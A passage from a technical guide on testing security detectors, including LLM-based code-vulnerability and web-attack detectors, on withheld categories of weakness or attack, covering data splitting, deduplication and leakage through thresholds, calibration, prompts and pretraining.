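The most direct remedy is to withhold a whole branch of the hierarchy. To withhold the CWE-913 branch from BlueCodeAgent, a tester would remove CWE-94 and its child CWE-95 from the knowledge base, then test on those two along with CWE-502 and CWE-915. Development would then include no sibling or parent of these four from that branch.

CWE-94's other parent, the injection class CWE-74, complicates this because it is also in BlueCodeAgent's knowledge base and its examples may include code injection. The tester could also remove CWE-74 and the other injection types, but following every such link soon produces very large groups. The pillar CWE-664 alone contains at least eight of BlueCodeAgent's 27 types, with four on each side of the split. A workable compromise is to stop at the class level, assign each type to one parent before seeing any results,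 and search the remaining development data for examples of the withheld weakness under other labels.

Testers can group weaknesses differently from MITRE's hierarchy. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) separates injection flaws from memory-safety flaws, and testers could also group weaknesses by how programmers fix them. Such groups may be more meaningful for a detector than MITRE's. Similarly, testers can keep all known variants and aliases of a malware family on the same side of the split. For bias groups, they can keep sex with gender identity and income with socio-economic status.

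Any such grouping should be labelled with the CWE version it follows. The relationships above come from versions 4.17 to 4.20. MITRE released version 5.0 on October 28, 2026, and changed how the catalogue represents relationships (*News & Events*, 2026).

### Measuring distance and reporting by it

A tester can also measure how similar the categories are. One method converts each example to an embedding and averages the embeddings within each category. The usual score for comparing two averages, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

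similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a study of biased requests, Guo and colleagues tested BlueCodeAgent on seven of the withheld groups, eight times each, using a different knowledge category each time. They compared the F1 score, averaged over three base models, with the cosine similarity between the test group and the knowledge category. For sexual orientation, the correlation was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship. The choice of knowledge category had a stronger effect on scores for workclass.

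They conclude that some groups are less sensitive than others to the kind of knowledge available. The evidence is thin because each correlation is based on eight points. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.66 to 0.74, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that the choice of knowledge had no effect, because F1 could vary a great deal between knowledge categories for reasons unrelated to their similarity scores.

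Embeddings may reflect an item's subject more than its risk. Two snippets from login pages may have similar embeddings even if one has an injection flaw and the other stores passwords badly. It therefore makes sense to check embedding distances against the taxonomy and to have a person read some of the closest pairs between the development and withheld categories.

Once testers have some measure of distance between categories, they should report scores for near and far categories separately. In Zaro's experiment, distributed floods had a close relative in training. Excluding them from the average over withheld families lowers XGBoost's score from 40.2% to about 28%, the random forest's from 76.2% to about 71%, the 1D-CNN's from 25.8% to about 11%, and the FT-Transformer's from 22.8% to about 7%. So most of the two neural networks' apparent ability to detect unseen attacks came from one easy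 family. Even the lower averages may be too high, because they still include single-source floods, which Zaro withheld while the related distributed floods stayed in training.

### How coarse the categories should be

Withholding larger groups makes a stricter test, but there are fewer of them. The CWE offers groups of very different sizes. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.19 and Version 4.19.1* counts 944 weaknesses, while the research hierarchy begins with only ten pillars, according to the *cwe views* page of Risk Based Prioritization's online guide. The two-level arrangement for reported vulnerabilities falls between these. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page describes it as deliberately incomplete and limited to the most common weaknesses.

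Average recall is less certain when there are few groups. If recall on withheld categories varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the mean over k independent categories is 30/√k, or 8 points for 14 categories, 15 points for four and 21 points for two. Withholding a large group also removes more of the development data, so part of any drop in recall may come from having fewer examples.

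The apparent precision of 14 fine categories is partly an illusion, though, because related categories tend to give similar scores. A standard formula for the effective number of independent categories is

effective number = k / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where k is the number of categories, m is the average number in each related group, and r is the correlation between scores within a group. With 14 types in four equal groups (m = 3.5) and r = 0.5, the effective number is 14 / 2.25, or about six. The standard error is then about 12 points instead of 8. Splitting those types further would add names to the results table without adding much evidence.

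The right level also depends on what the deployer expects to face. A company worried about the next variant of a known malware family can learn a lot from a test that leaves related families in training, because its own training data will include them too. The same test would be far too easy for a company worried about a kind of attack it has never encountered. Where the data allow it, a tester can cover both cases by withholding single types and then whole groups, scoring the same items each time. In the toy example, the detector caught 13 of 20 SQL injections when command injection was still in training. If it caught only 3 after the tester withheld both, then 10 of those 13 detections had depended on training with command injection.

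## Procedures for dividing the categories

After deciding which categories count as different, the tester assigns each item to the development set or the test set, or leaves it out. Most items are easy to place. The difficult ones belong to two categories or closely resemble an item in the other set.

### The basic algorithm

1. List every category that each unsafe item carries.
2. Link near-duplicates to each other, and link each vulnerable snippet to its repaired version. Items joined by a link, or by a chain of links, form a cluster. Give the cluster every category that any of its members carries.
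3. Choose the category, or group of categories, to withhold.
4. Put a cluster in the test if all its categories are withheld and in development if none are. Drop it if it has some of each.
5. Divide the safe items that have no link to an unsafe one separately, keeping each cluster of them together.
6. Check that no development item carries a withheld category and that no cluster has members on both sides.

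A leave-one-category-out test repeats steps 3, 4 and 6 for each category and can keep the same division of safe items throughout.

Here are ten invented items, two of which carry two CWE types:

| Item | Categories | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CWE-89 (SQL injection) | 8, its repaired version |
| 2 | CWE-89 and CWE-78 (command injection) | 4, a near-copy |
| 3 | CWE-78 | |
| 4 | CWE-78 | 2 |
| 5 | CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) | |
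| 6 | CWE-787 and CWE-416 (use after free) | |
| 7 | CWE-416 | 9, its repaired version |
| 8 | Safe | 1 |
| 9 | Safe | 7 |
| 10 | Safe | |

Suppose step 5 puts item 10 in the test. The four rounds then look like this:

| Withheld | Test | Dropped | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-89 | 1, 8, 10 | 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| CWE-78 | 3, 10 | 2, 4 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| CWE-787 | 5, 10 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
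| CWE-416 | 7, 9, 10 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |

In the first round, item 2 can't go into development because it contains SQL injection. It doesn't belong in the test either, since a detector could flag it for command injection, which the detector saw in development. Item 4 is a near-copy of item 2, so it probably contains the same SQL injection, even though its only label is command injection.

Keeping each vulnerable snippet with its repaired version prevents a detector from being trained on one and tested on the other. Ievtushenko and colleagues followed this rule before they withheld projects, dates and fix patterns, in that order. If either snippet in a pair duplicated one they already had, they discarded the pair.

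### Items with several categories

Wang and colleagues followed a strict rule of dropping mixed items. They trained a code-writing model on problems involving injection flaws and tested it on memory-safety flaws, then did the reverse. Each time, they excluded any training problem that also involved a flaw from the withheld group. A tester who needs the mixed items could keep them in the test and report the score on them separately.

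Both approaches need complete labels, which public vulnerability data often lacks. *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping* (2026) points out that a vulnerability record typically gets one CWE type even though the vulnerability may show several weaknesses. If the missing label is the withheld type, the item goes into the development data and step 6 won't catch it.

Incorrect extra labels lead testers to discard usable items. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) checks the labels in the US National Vulnerability Database. One record has labels for command injection and two forms of cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page that other people will open), but the evidence supports only the cross-site scripting labels. A tester withholding both forms of cross-site scripting would drop this record because of the incorrect command injection label.

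The same audit confirmed 434 wrong labels and found that about 80% of the confusions were between different families of weakness. Withholding a whole branch of the CWE therefore offers little protection against labelling errors, and a person still needs to read the development items closest to the withheld category.

### Finding near-duplicates

Most near-duplicates share a category, so withholding the category keeps them together. Linking is for near-duplicates that span categories, some of which form large clusters. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten datasets that represent programs as images. In the Malimg dataset, they found one cluster of near-identical images with 106 labelled Autorun.K and 800 labelled Yuner.A. A tester who withheld only Autorun.K would leave 800 near-copies in training.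 Step 4 would drop the whole cluster, so it is better to treat the two names as one family and withhold both.

Comparing file hashes misses many duplicates, as Raff and Nicholas warned. The creators of MalNet-Tiny, a collection of Android malware images, had removed files with identical hashes, but Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of its test images matched a training image pixel for pixel.

It is best to compare items in the form the defence reads. Larson and Leach found near-duplicates for 2.2% of the MOTIF files when they represented the files as numerical features, and for 19.7% when they turned the same files into images.

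Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, compared Windows malware files by their executable parts alone and kept one file from each group of matches. This removed 79.8% of BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious files. They divided their safe files by software component, so two versions of the same program were never on opposite sides of the split.

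The similarity threshold can be too strict or too loose. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, removed Java methods that scored at least 0.8 on a measure of overlap, but the resulting split was equivalent to a random one, apparently because few methods met this strict threshold. With a loose threshold, chains of weak links can join most of the dataset into a single cluster, leaving nothing to divide.

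Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, encountered the single-cluster problem with biochemical data. Their software breaks an oversized cluster into smaller, densely linked groups and assigns each whole group to either training or test. It then deletes every training item that is still linked to a test item. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, instead removes test items that are too similar to training items. For a withheld category, deleting from the development data is usually better, because deleting from the test data would remove the members of the category that most resemble known risks, which could make the category look harder to detect than it is.

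The final check can be a single number. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, defines the leakage rate as

leakage rate = test items whose cluster also has a member in training / all test items.

The random split has a rate of 0.75, while the split by cluster has a rate of 0. Splitting by cluster guarantees a rate of 0 if the tester followed the steps correctly, so the check can't detect copies that the linking step missed. Repeating it with a looser threshold or a different measure of similarity may find some of them.

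### How many categories to withhold, and how often

There are several ways to choose the withheld categories in step 3. This table compares them for a dataset with 14 categories:

| Method | Versions of the defence to develop | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed division | 1 | Performance on the particular categories withheld |
| Leave one out | 14 | Performance on a new category when the other 13 are known |
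| Leave two out, in seven separate pairs | 7 | Performance on a new category when 12 others are known |
| Leave two out, in every possible pair | 91 | The same, and how much detection of each category relies on each of the others |
| All-pairs matrix | 14 | How well knowledge of one category alone helps with each of the others |

A fixed division takes the least work, and it makes results easy to compare because everyone can use the same test. *VOLTRON* (2025), which presents a malware detector, uses an 80–20 division of families. JavaVulBench supplies five splits of the same Java code, including one that withholds families of CWE types. UniXcoder, a language model that Szolnoki and Antal trained to find vulnerabilities, had an F1 of 0.446 on the random split and 0.345 on the split that withholds families.

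A fixed division has a weakness, since the result depends on which categories happen to be withheld. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied detectors that pass suspicious web requests on for closer examination. They withheld seven families of attack, one at a time, and let each detector pass on 5% of ordinary requests. On four of the seven families, ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other six, came within two percentage points of Jev, a commercial model that they did not train.

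Path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, gave a very different result. ModernBERT flagged 99.8% of these attacks when it was trained on this family and 55.4% when it was not. A tester who withheld one family at random would have a four-in-seven chance of concluding that ModernBERT is almost as good as Jev, and a one-in-seven chance of finding that it misses nearly half of the attacks.

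Chance in training also affects the results, as it did for Zaro's random forest on port scans. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without path traversal, and it passed on between 50% and 81% of the withheld attacks. Withholding each available category in turn removes the chance involved in choosing among them, but a tester still has to repeat the training to measure the variation between runs.

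BlueCodeAgent's test used one fixed division of its 27 weakness types. Rotating which types were withheld would have taken fairly little extra work, since the system needs no retraining, and Guo and colleagues could then have reported a score for every type.

More rounds don't create more categories, however. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For predicting how a model will perform on a new person, the dataset has 30 independent units, no matter how often the researcher reshuffles the segments. Likewise, BlueCodeAgent's 140 vulnerable snippets cover only 14 weakness types.

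Withholding several categories at once is useful when they are related or very small. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many CWE types in real-world vulnerability datasets have only one or two examples. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, though. There are 1,001 ways to withhold four of 14 categories, so testers normally use a few separate groups or a random sample of combinations.

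An all-pairs matrix has one row for each training category and one column for each test category. Its rows show which categories are most useful for training a detector to recognise the others, and its columns show which are easiest to detect without having seen them. The scores don't predict how a real product would perform, since nobody would develop a defence from a single category. The matrix also needs plenty of data in every category. *You Only Train Once* (2025) trains detectors on one CWE type at a time, including one type with only 162 vulnerable functions, and attributes low precision and recall, even on the type used in training, to the shortage of data. A low score might mean that two weaknesses have little in common, or only that the training category was too small.

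### Choosing the difficulty

Patel and colleagues used an all-pairs matrix to build tests of a chosen difficulty because XGBoost reaches 99.64% on ordinary malware data, which leaves almost no room to show that another detector is better. Companies can measure tiny improvements on tens of millions of files, but academics rarely have that many.

One study used the 184 most common families in VirusShare, a public malware collection, as labelled by AVClass. Each family had 8,000 files for training and 2,000 for testing. The researchers trained a separate copy of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on each family together with 8,000 safe files. Testing each of the 184 detectors on every family gave a 184 by 184 matrix M, in which M[t, v] is the recall on family v after training on family t.

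The next step is to search the matrix for training families T and test families V that satisfy

|M[t, v] − τ| ≤ ε for every t in T and every v in V,

where τ is the target recall and ε is the tolerance, initially 0.05. The search works as follows:

1. List all pairs (t, v) whose recall is within ε of τ.
2. Draw a pair at random. Discard it if t is already in T or v is already in V.
3. Compare t with every test family chosen so far, and v with every training family chosen so far. Discard the pair if any of those recalls is outside the tolerance.
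4. Otherwise, add t to T and v to V. Stop when each has ten families.
5. If 1,000 attempts aren't enough, increase ε by 0.05 and continue with the families already chosen.

Suppose the target recall is 0.5 and the search has already chosen A for training and X for testing. It then draws B for training and Y for testing. Training on B gives a recall of 0.52 on Y, and training on A gives 0.47 on Y, but training on B gives 0.80 on X. The search discards the new pair because 0.80 is too far from the target. Without this check, a test could average 0.5 by mixing families that every detector catches with families that none catch.

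The published pseudocode has no separate check for families that appear on both sides of a split. The main condition normally prevents this overlap, because a detector's recall on its own training family should be close to 1. With a target of 0.9, however, a wider tolerance could let such a family through, so anyone reusing the method should add an explicit check.

Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each of three targets: 0.9 (Easy), 0.5 (Medium) and 0.25 (Hard). They then trained and tested four detectors on them:

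| Detector | Normal split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, using features designed by experts | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Byte n-grams (runs of six bytes) | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConvGCT, an extension of MalConv | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

The harder splits lowered every detector's score, even though the search used only MalConv's results. XGBoost uses quite different information from MalConv and is far more accurate on the normal split, but its score fell by 27 points on the Hard splits. Some families therefore seem to have little in common, however a detector represents them. Patel and colleagues also built the matrix with XGBoost and found nearly the same pattern.

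Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but that doesn't fit well with the Hard column. Half of the test files appear to be safe, so a detector that labelled every file safe would have an accuracy of 50%, and two of the detectors score below that. The figures for the modified splits may instead be recall on malware. If so, they don't measure false alarms, and they aren't directly comparable with the normal column if that one does show accuracy.

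Using MalConv for the search may also have affected the comparison. MalConvGCT lost 60 points between the normal and Hard splits, more than twice as many as XGBoost. It may be worse at generalising to new families, but the search also selected families on which MalConv, a very similar network, had failed. Patel and colleagues warn that splits built with one type of model may be unfairly hard for an improved version of it. The safest choice for the search is a model unrelated to any of the detectors being compared.

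### Why the best or worst families don't work

A simpler procedure would be to rank the families by how well training on each one prepares a detector for the others. Patel and colleagues tried training on the best families, which should make the test easy, and on the worst, which should make it hard.

After training on the five best families, MalConv had an average recall of about 70%, but its recall on individual families varied widely. Families that every detector catches, or that every detector misses, don't help show which detector is better. Adding training families didn't provide a way to adjust the difficulty, because average recall moved up and down between 71% and 81% as the number rose from five to 35.

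The ten worst families caused the opposite problem. MalConv caught nearly 100% of their malware and almost none from the other families. The ten were so distinctive that the detector could learn to recognise each one and treat everything else as safe. If every detector did the same, they would all score close to zero on new families and the test couldn't rank them.

### Hard tests and performance in use

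A test built this way can show which of two detectors performs better on difficult families, because both are tested on the same ones. The ten splits also allow a statistical comparison. Patel and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon test, which uses the difference between the two detectors on each split. But there are only 184 families, so ten splits of 20 must repeat some of them. The ten differences therefore aren't fully independent, and the Wilcoxon test may overstate how certain the result is.

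The researchers picked the withheld families according to how well a detector did on them. Attackers don't release malware that way, so the scores don't estimate how often a detector will catch the next new family. XGBoost scored from 72.80% to 99.08% on families from the same pool, depending on the target the researchers had set. Estimating performance in use requires choosing withheld families without looking at any detector's results, either at random or by the date they appeared.

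Other ways of making training and test data differ have a similar drawback. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) compares splitting methods on general datasets. The two that produced the least similar training and test data gave scores that were too high on easy datasets and too low on hard ones. The study attributes this to biases in the splitting methods rather than to the true difficulty of the tasks.

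The most developed of the newer methods come from biology and drug research. In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) treat splitting as an optimisation problem. Their software, DataSAIL, tries to minimise the total similarity between items on different sides of the split, while keeping each side at the requested size and with the same mix of classes. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. DataSAIL therefore groups similar items first and then optimises the placement of the groups.

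A security tester could use DataSAIL to decide which groups of weaknesses belong on the same side of the development-test split. This would save a lot of manual checking, but DataSAIL makes the two sides as different as the data allow, so the resulting test may be harder than anything the defence will face in use.

A stricter split can change how two models compare. Lavertu and colleagues predicted the strength of antimicrobial peptides (short protein fragments that kill microbes) with a linear model and a neural network. On a random split, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.60 for the linear model and 0.66 for the neural network. On a split that kept related peptides together, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.51, so the neural network's advantage disappeared.

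They also suggest a way to make the test realistically difficult. The tester collects a sample of items from actual use, measures how far each is from its nearest training item, and sets the similarity threshold so that the test items are about as far from their nearest training items. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) has a related method that lets the tester directly control the similarity between test and training items.

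Security testers can use past malware families as stand-ins for future ones, which they can't sample. For each past family, they could measure how far its earliest files were from all the malware known at the time, then choose withheld families at similar distances from the development data. A random split probably gives a poor estimate of those distances. When Larson and Leach trained on MOTIF files from before February 2020 and tested on later ones, 2.3% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with about 18% for random splits of the same size.

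## Keeping the withheld category out of every fitted part

A correct split keeps the withheld category out of the training data. But a defence usually has other parts that someone sets by looking at examples, and the category can get in through any of them:

| Part of the defence | How the withheld category gets in | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of its items stay in, or help decide which features the detector uses | Split first, then fit everything, including the list of features, on the development side |
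| Choice of model | Developers compare versions on validation data that includes it | Choose using the other categories |
| Threshold | Developers move it until the defence catches the category | Set it from safe items alone |
| Calibration | Its items help to convert scores into probabilities | Refit the conversion without them |
| Retrieval store | The defence looks up stored examples of it | Filter the store before the test |
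| Prompt | The wording names it, or developers revise the wording after seeing errors on it | Write a general prompt beforehand and freeze it |
| Hand-written rules | The authors have studied examples of it | Use rules that predate the category, or authors who haven't seen the examples |
| Pretraining | The underlying language model has read about it | No complete fix |

Even a small leak can raise test scores. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested this on vulnerability detection by adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data. F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion.

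### Seven families of web attack

Kisielewicz and colleagues kept each withheld family out of training, calibration and the choice of every threshold. In their setup, a fast detector checks every request sent to a website. It closes most of them as harmless and passes the rest to a slower examiner, which could be a large language model or a person. An attack that the detector closes never reaches the examiner. The detector may pass on at most 5% of ordinary requests because the examiner has little time.

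The ordinary requests come from a public recording of people using 692 real websites. The attacks come from a public collection of payloads, the pieces of text that carry an attack. The seven attack families are cross-site scripting, path traversal, command execution, SQL injection, Log4Shell (a 2021 flaw in a popular logging library), Shellshock (a 2014 flaw in the Unix shell Bash) and XML external entities (which can make a server load a file the attacker chooses).

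The program that comes with these payloads sends them all in the same simple form of request. To test whether this form alone revealed the attacks, the team trained a classifier on each request's method, content type, host, path and parameter names, but not on the parameters' values. It separated attacks from ordinary traffic perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The team therefore put each payload into a real browsing request, replacing the value of one parameter. The same classifier's AUROC then fell to 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

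Besides ModernBERT, the team trained two other detectors on these requests. One was Laya, a somewhat larger model designed to answer yes-or-no questions. The other was an n-gram model that uses runs of three to five characters. For path traversal, the team could score the same attacks with versions of each detector that had and had not trained on the family. The share of attacks passed on fell least for ModernBERT, from 99.8% with training on the family to 55.4% without it. Laya's share fell from 99.3% to 31.1%, and the n-gram model's fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

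This table gives the share of attacks in each withheld family that the detectors let through. It also includes two commercial models that the team didn't train, Jev and Clef. The path traversal figures here cover more attacks than the matched ones, so they differ slightly.

| Withheld family | Attacks tested | ModernBERT | Laya | n-gram model | Jev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2,839 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
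| Path traversal | 2,858 | 56% | 32% | 3% | 99% | 98% |
| Command execution | 1,162 | 98% | 97% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| SQL injection | 427 | 94% | 93% | 68% | 99% | 99% |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 82% | 98% | 36% | 100% | 99% |
| XML external entities | 35 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Shellshock | 23 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Withholding barely affected ModernBERT on four of the seven families. Some of these four closely resemble families that stayed in training. Shellshock payloads contain shell commands, for example, so training on command execution probably helps. The two perfect scores at the bottom of the ModernBERT column come from so few attacks that the true rates could be as low as 90% and 85%.

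Another cause of the n-gram model's good results was that the payloads have some punctuation written as codes, such as `%28` for an opening bracket, which browsers seldom do. `%28` appears in at least 67% of the payloads in four of the families, but in none of the path traversal payloads. When the team decoded all the requests and retrained the n-gram model, it forwarded 15% of withheld cross-site scripting instead of 88%, and 14% of command execution instead of 86%. ModernBERT's results hardly changed.

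The drop for a withheld family also depends partly on the ordinary traffic the detector has learned to treat as normal. When that traffic came from another dataset, CSIC 2010, ModernBERT passed on 83% of withheld path traversal requests and the n-gram model passed on 48%.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without path traversal, using the same data and settings each time, but the results ranged from 50% to 81%, with a mean of 62%. Three runs that started from the same random seed still differed, scoring 53%, 55% and 81%, because calculations on a graphics processor can vary slightly from run to run.

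A developer couldn't have picked the best run by looking at the known families, because all ten runs passed on between 98.4% and 99.4% of those attacks. But a developer whose validation data included path traversal would have picked the run that scored 81%. The reported result would then be 19 points above the average, although nobody had trained the detector on path traversal.

Developers can choose settings without using the test category by withholding a second category for validation. If path traversal is the test category, they could train each candidate without path traversal or SQL injection, measure how well it detects SQL injection, and repeat this for the other five known categories. They then train the final version on all six known categories, using the settings that performed best. This takes considerable computation, because seven test categories with six validation categories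 each require 42 training runs per candidate.

Averaging the runs avoids having to choose one. When the team averaged the probabilities from all ten, the combined detector passed on 75% of path traversal.

### Thresholds and calibration

Choosing a threshold on data that includes the withheld category can leak that category into the defence, even if the detector was never trained on it. Suppose known attacks score between 0.7 and 1, the withheld family scores between 0.3 and 0.6, and nearly all safe items score below 0.2. A developer who looks only at known attacks might set the threshold at 0.65, which misses the whole withheld family. If the validation data included that family, the developer would probably choose something like 0.25 and catch all of it.

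Setting the threshold from safe items alone keeps the withheld category out of it. Kisielewicz and colleagues set theirs at the score that 5% of ordinary requests exceed, much as Zaro did with 1% of network connections. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses known attacks to set its limits. On average, the rule should close at most 5% of attacks if new attacks come from the same mix as the known ones. With ModernBERT, it closed 1.2% of known attacks but 65% of withheld path traversal attacks.

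Calibration turns a detector's raw scores into probabilities. The usual method in this study, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to examples whose labels are known. The curve always rises, so it doesn't change how requests rank or which ones are in the top 5%. But it does change the probability an analyst uses to decide whether to worry about a request.

After calibration on the other six families, ModernBERT often gave path traversal requests a probability below 5% of being an attack, even though the calculation treated attacks and ordinary requests as equally common. The share of attacks below 5% ranged from 37% to 60% over ten runs for path traversal, and from 12% to 51% over seven runs for Log4Shell. Averaging the ten path traversal runs still left 38% of the attacks below 5%.

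In the three main runs, ModernBERT gave 76% of payloads that used plain `../` sequences, the most familiar form of path traversal, an attack probability below 5%. Many of the withheld attacks scored higher than most ordinary requests. But the known attacks scored higher still, so middling scores in the calibration data nearly always belonged to harmless traffic, and the fitted curve mapped them to low probabilities. Adding path traversal to the calibration data would have corrected the curve and hidden the problem from the tester.

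### Retrieved examples and prompts

A retrieval store is the easiest part to clean, because the tester can delete the withheld category's examples and rebuild the search index. The tester must also delete any summaries or rules that a language model wrote from those examples. If the defence adds new cases to its store while it runs, the tester should switch that off, or the first test items could become examples for the later ones.

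The same filtering should apply to every system in a comparison. Guo and colleagues compare BlueCodeAgent with Vul-RAG, which retrieves knowledge from a database of publicly reported vulnerabilities. That database probably contains many of the weakness types withheld from BlueCodeAgent. Vul-RAG's F1 on vulnerable code was 0.63 with GPT-4o and 0.76 with Claude, compared with 0.68 and 0.77 for BlueCodeAgent. If Vul-RAG had examples of the withheld types, the comparison understates BlueCodeAgent's advantage.

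Prompts can leak a category in a few words, as when a reminder told BlueCodeAgent's base models to look out for ransomware. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) measured the effect of such hints. They gave eight language models vulnerable code from the Linux kernel and its repaired version, first with a general question and then with the name of the weakness to check for.

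Naming the weakness changed average accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it greatly changed how some models behaved. On vulnerabilities from before 2025, Mistral flagged 88.2% of vulnerable code without the hint and 20.1% with it, while the share of repaired code it correctly passed rose from 10.5% to 73.9%. Mistral was close to guessing both times, but a tester who reported only recall would conclude that the hint had ruined it. Stronger models may make better use of a hint, so these results don't show that it is safe to leave one in.

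A general prompt avoids naming the withheld category. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked Jev and Clef whether a request tries to attack, exploit, probe or abuse the application, without naming any category. They wrote the question before running any model and didn't change it afterwards. A developer who keeps rewording a prompt until it works on the withheld category is fitting the prompt to that category, even if the prompt never names it.

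### Hand-written rules

Rule authors can't forget a category at will, so testers have to rely on dates or on different people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used dates in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, writing their rules from 229 security advisories published before 1 April 2026. The rules find flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and can operate its files and programs. After finalising the rules, the team collected 217 later advisories and tested the rules on them once.

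The rules extend two existing tools that search source code for dangerous patterns:

| Tool | Earlier advisories detected | Later advisories detected |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with the new rules | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with the new rules | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The new rules worked about as well on later advisories as on the ones they came from. This is good evidence that the rules do more than match the names and quirks of individual pieces of code. But this isn't a held-out category test, because the eight most common weakness types appear in both the earlier and the later advisories. Authorisation bypass (CWE-863), for example, accounts for 40 of the earlier advisories and 37 of the later ones.

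The scoring also counted an advisory as detected if a tool raised an alarm anywhere in a file that the repair changed, so a rule that fires often could get credit for a flaw it hadn't found. When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on the whole of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the alarms, only six were correct.

The same material could support an approximate test on withheld categories. Each rule's record cites at least one advisory, so a tester could remove all the rules derived from path traversal advisories and see how many path traversal flaws the remaining rules detect. The test would be somewhat too easy, since the authors had read the path traversal advisories when they wrote the other rules. Asking someone else to write rules from the remaining advisories would be stricter, though an experienced author will know about path traversal anyway.

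An old release of a rule set can give a cleaner test. Kisielewicz and colleagues took the June 2021 release of the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for filtering web traffic. Log4Shell became public that December, so nobody had written a rule for it. With its default settings, the old release still blocked every Log4Shell payload in a request parameter, while blocking 2.4% of ordinary requests. An existing rule against Unix shell commands matches text of the form `${...}`, which Log4Shell also uses.

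That rule doesn't check request headers, where real Log4Shell attacks often place the payload. When the team moved the same payloads into the headers, the old release blocked only 2% of them. A 2026 release, written with knowledge of Log4Shell, blocked them in both places.

### Pretraining

Testers can't remove a category from a commercial language model's training data, and they usually can't find out whether it was there. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that data leakage, in pretraining or later, was present or likely in 47 of the papers, only ten of which discussed it.

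This changes the meaning of the high scores that Kisielewicz and colleagues report for Jev and Clef. They didn't train these models, so withholding a family could affect only the models' calibration and thresholds. But calibration keeps requests in the same order, and the threshold depends only on ordinary requests. If 5% of ordinary requests score above 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 whether the withheld family is SQL injection or path traversal. A request that scores 0.4 gets passed on in every round.

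The seen-unseen gap for Jev and Clef is therefore zero by construction, and it would be zero even if they had memorised every payload. Their pretraining data may well have included many of the payloads, since the collection is public and Shellshock has been widely known since 2014. Their scores show that a company can use these models to detect attacks missing from its own data, but not how the models would handle a kind of attack that was also missing from their pretraining.

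High scores on one dataset don't guarantee high scores on another. On ECML/PKDD 2007, an older collection whose ordinary requests are artificial, Jev passed on only 10% of withheld LDAP injection attacks, which tamper with directory lookups. ModernBERT, trained on the dataset's other attack families, passed on all of them, probably because most attack families in the dataset share a cue that the ordinary requests lack.

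### Newer exploits and their safe twins

Newer test items are less likely to have been in the pretraining data. Kisielewicz and colleagues used templates from a public vulnerability scanner to collect exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. The pass rate was 98% for Jev, 97% for Clef, 68% for ModernBERT and 41% for the n-gram model.

But a scanner's requests look different from ordinary browsing even apart from the attack text. They often go to administration pages and contain random strings. To measure how much these differences helped the detectors, the team made harmless copies of 62 exploit requests, replacing the attack with a legitimate value, such as a search term or a file name, and changing nothing else. They also trained versions of the detectors on exploits from 2015 to 2024, as a company with a good archive might do.

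| Detector | Exploit requests passed on | Safe twins passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 37% |
| Clef | 98% | 27% |
| ModernBERT | 67% | 1% |
| ModernBERT, with older exploits | 100% | 89% |
| n-gram model | 39% | 3% |
| n-gram model, with older exploits | 87% | 52% |
| Format only, with older exploits | 100% | 100% |

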